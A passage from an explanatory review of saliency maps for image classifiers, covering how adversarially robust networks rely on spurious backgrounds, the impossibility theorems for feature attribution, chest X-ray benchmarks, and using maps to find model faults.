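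| Loss | Core feature only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ℓ2 attack | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| ℓ∞ attack, spurious feature three times as large | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Without an attack, the spurious feature only adds error. Under an ℓ2 attack it helps, because the attacker has to divide the budget between two features. An ℓ∞ attack can change both features by the full budget, so the spurious feature helps only if it is large compared with the budget. (In the last row, the model divides the spurious feature's weight by three to compensate for its size.) Training against ℓ2 attacks therefore tends to make a network use many features, including some that only add error when there is no attack.

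Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 robust networks, using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with five budgets for each norm. ImageNet-9 places objects on new backgrounds, taken either from the same class or at random. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds shows how much a network relies on the background. Waterbirds combines pictures of land birds and water birds with land and water backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of the training images. For this test, they retrained only the last layer of each network. Two other datasets mark the regions that belong to the object or define the class, so the researchers could add noise inside or outside them.

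| Test | ℓ2-trained networks | ℓ∞-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: larger drop than the standard network | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds: larger drop than the standard network | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10: relative sensitivity to the object | Lower | Lower |
| Salient ImageNet-1M: relative sensitivity to the defining regions | Lower | Not lower |

In the ImageNet-9 comparison, random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget (5) by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the standard network. The evidence for ℓ2 training is fairly strong because all four tests agree. The evidence for ℓ∞ training is weak because five or six networks out of ten is about the number expected by chance.

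Robust networks are also less accurate to begin with, and a network that recognises objects poorly may have to rely on the background. Moayeri and colleagues partly address this with two more datasets. On ordinary photographs degraded by noise or blur, accuracy fell in proportion to each network's normal accuracy. On photographs of household objects in unusual settings and positions, the robust networks' accuracy fell by more than that proportion. Comparing them with a standard network of equally low accuracy, like the undertrained control in Zhang and Zhu's experiments, would have been more direct.

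A map can highlight the object even if the network depends heavily on the background, because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, and replacing the background is a large change. In the one-ReLU network from the discussion of Integrated Gradients, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, but the output falls from 1 to 0 when x falls from 2 to 0. Similarly, a robust network's output could stay the same under small changes to grass or water but change when the grass or water is removed. Its map would then be accurate for small changes but understate how much the network depends on the background.

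### The impossibility theorems

Methods such as Integrated Gradients compare the image with a baseline and so take large changes into account. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this doesn't make them reliable guides to how a network responds near the image. A network with one pixel is enough to illustrate the problem. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the output at the image minus the output at 0. Take three functions that are all 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, where the image lies, and that keep their direction beyond it:

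| Function | Integrated Gradients | Plain gradient at x = 1 | Effect of a slightly brighter pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 at x = ½, then stays flat | 1 | 0 | None |
| Rises to 2 at x = ½, then falls | 1 | −2 | Output falls |

The score of 1 can't tell a user which of the three effects to expect. Theorem 3.3 extends this to many features under three main assumptions:

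- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.
- The baseline extends beyond the small interval in which the user wants to know the network's behaviour.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are.

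Suppose a user wants to decide from the map whether a pixel affects the output near the image. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of detecting an effect in any model that has one, and specificity the lowest probability of correctly reporting no effect in any model that has none. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so no rule for reading the map can guarantee better results than guessing. This limit applies to the worst case, and a map may still be informative about a particular trained network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a very simple family of one-variable functions, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average.

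The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. For small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether a pixel has an effect (Proposition 3.5), but how small the changes must be depends on the network. In experiments with standard networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the researchers changed single pixels, typically by up to 10% of their range. All the methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, performed close to random guessing. A robust network's gradient tends to change more slowly, so it might stay informative over larger pixel changes. Repeating the experiments with robust networks would directly test whether their maps are more useful.

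Robustness is less likely to help Integrated Gradients, because the proof still holds when the user knows that the network's output can't change faster than a fixed rate. Such a limit does help with checking the network directly. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the pixels many times and recording the output. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, and a 1-Lipschitz network, about 20,000 evaluations detect an effect of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This takes much more computation than a saliency map but comes with a guarantee.

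### Chest X-ray benchmarks

Two benchmarks suggest that the maps of standard models fall short in medical use. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia or of air around the lung. The maps located these findings less well than networks trained to locate them, and each method failed at least one of the study's tests, which included parameter randomisation. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did worse than the radiologists, and the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

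A poor match doesn't prove that a map is wrong, because the network may have reached the right diagnosis from the wrong part of the X-ray. Neither benchmark covered adversarially trained models, so they don't show whether robust training would narrow the gap. Radiologists gave Han and colleagues' robust maps better ratings, which suggests that it might, but a rating is a much less precise measure than an outline drawn on the scan.

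### Using maps to find faults

Defenders of saliency maps reply that a map can expose a fault without being a complete explanation. In a well-known example, which Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge, a map made with LIME revealed that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. Moayeri and colleagues, though critical of robust training, note that other researchers have used the clear gradients of robust models to debug classifiers.

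*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to the study of unknown spurious features and argues that some explanations may reveal such a feature. It proposes a different method for comparing explanations from spurious and normal models, which works for all types of explanation. Both studies may be right. A measurable difference between the two models' maps shows that the maps contain information about the fault, but a developer usually has only the faulty model and no clean one to compare it with.

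Evidence from users is less encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which saliency maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did. Students in a 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues reported more trust when they saw a robust model's map, but they weren't looking for faults.

The wolf example worked because snow is visible and is an odd reason to call an animal a wolf. When a developer suspects a visible feature like this, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for images that contain it and for the class it is thought to predict. A tag that appears bright in the map is still only grounds for suspicion, given the false alarms. The next step is to paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change, which is how the researchers identified their spurious networks. This check works equally well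 for standard and robust models, so a developer can run it on the model in use.
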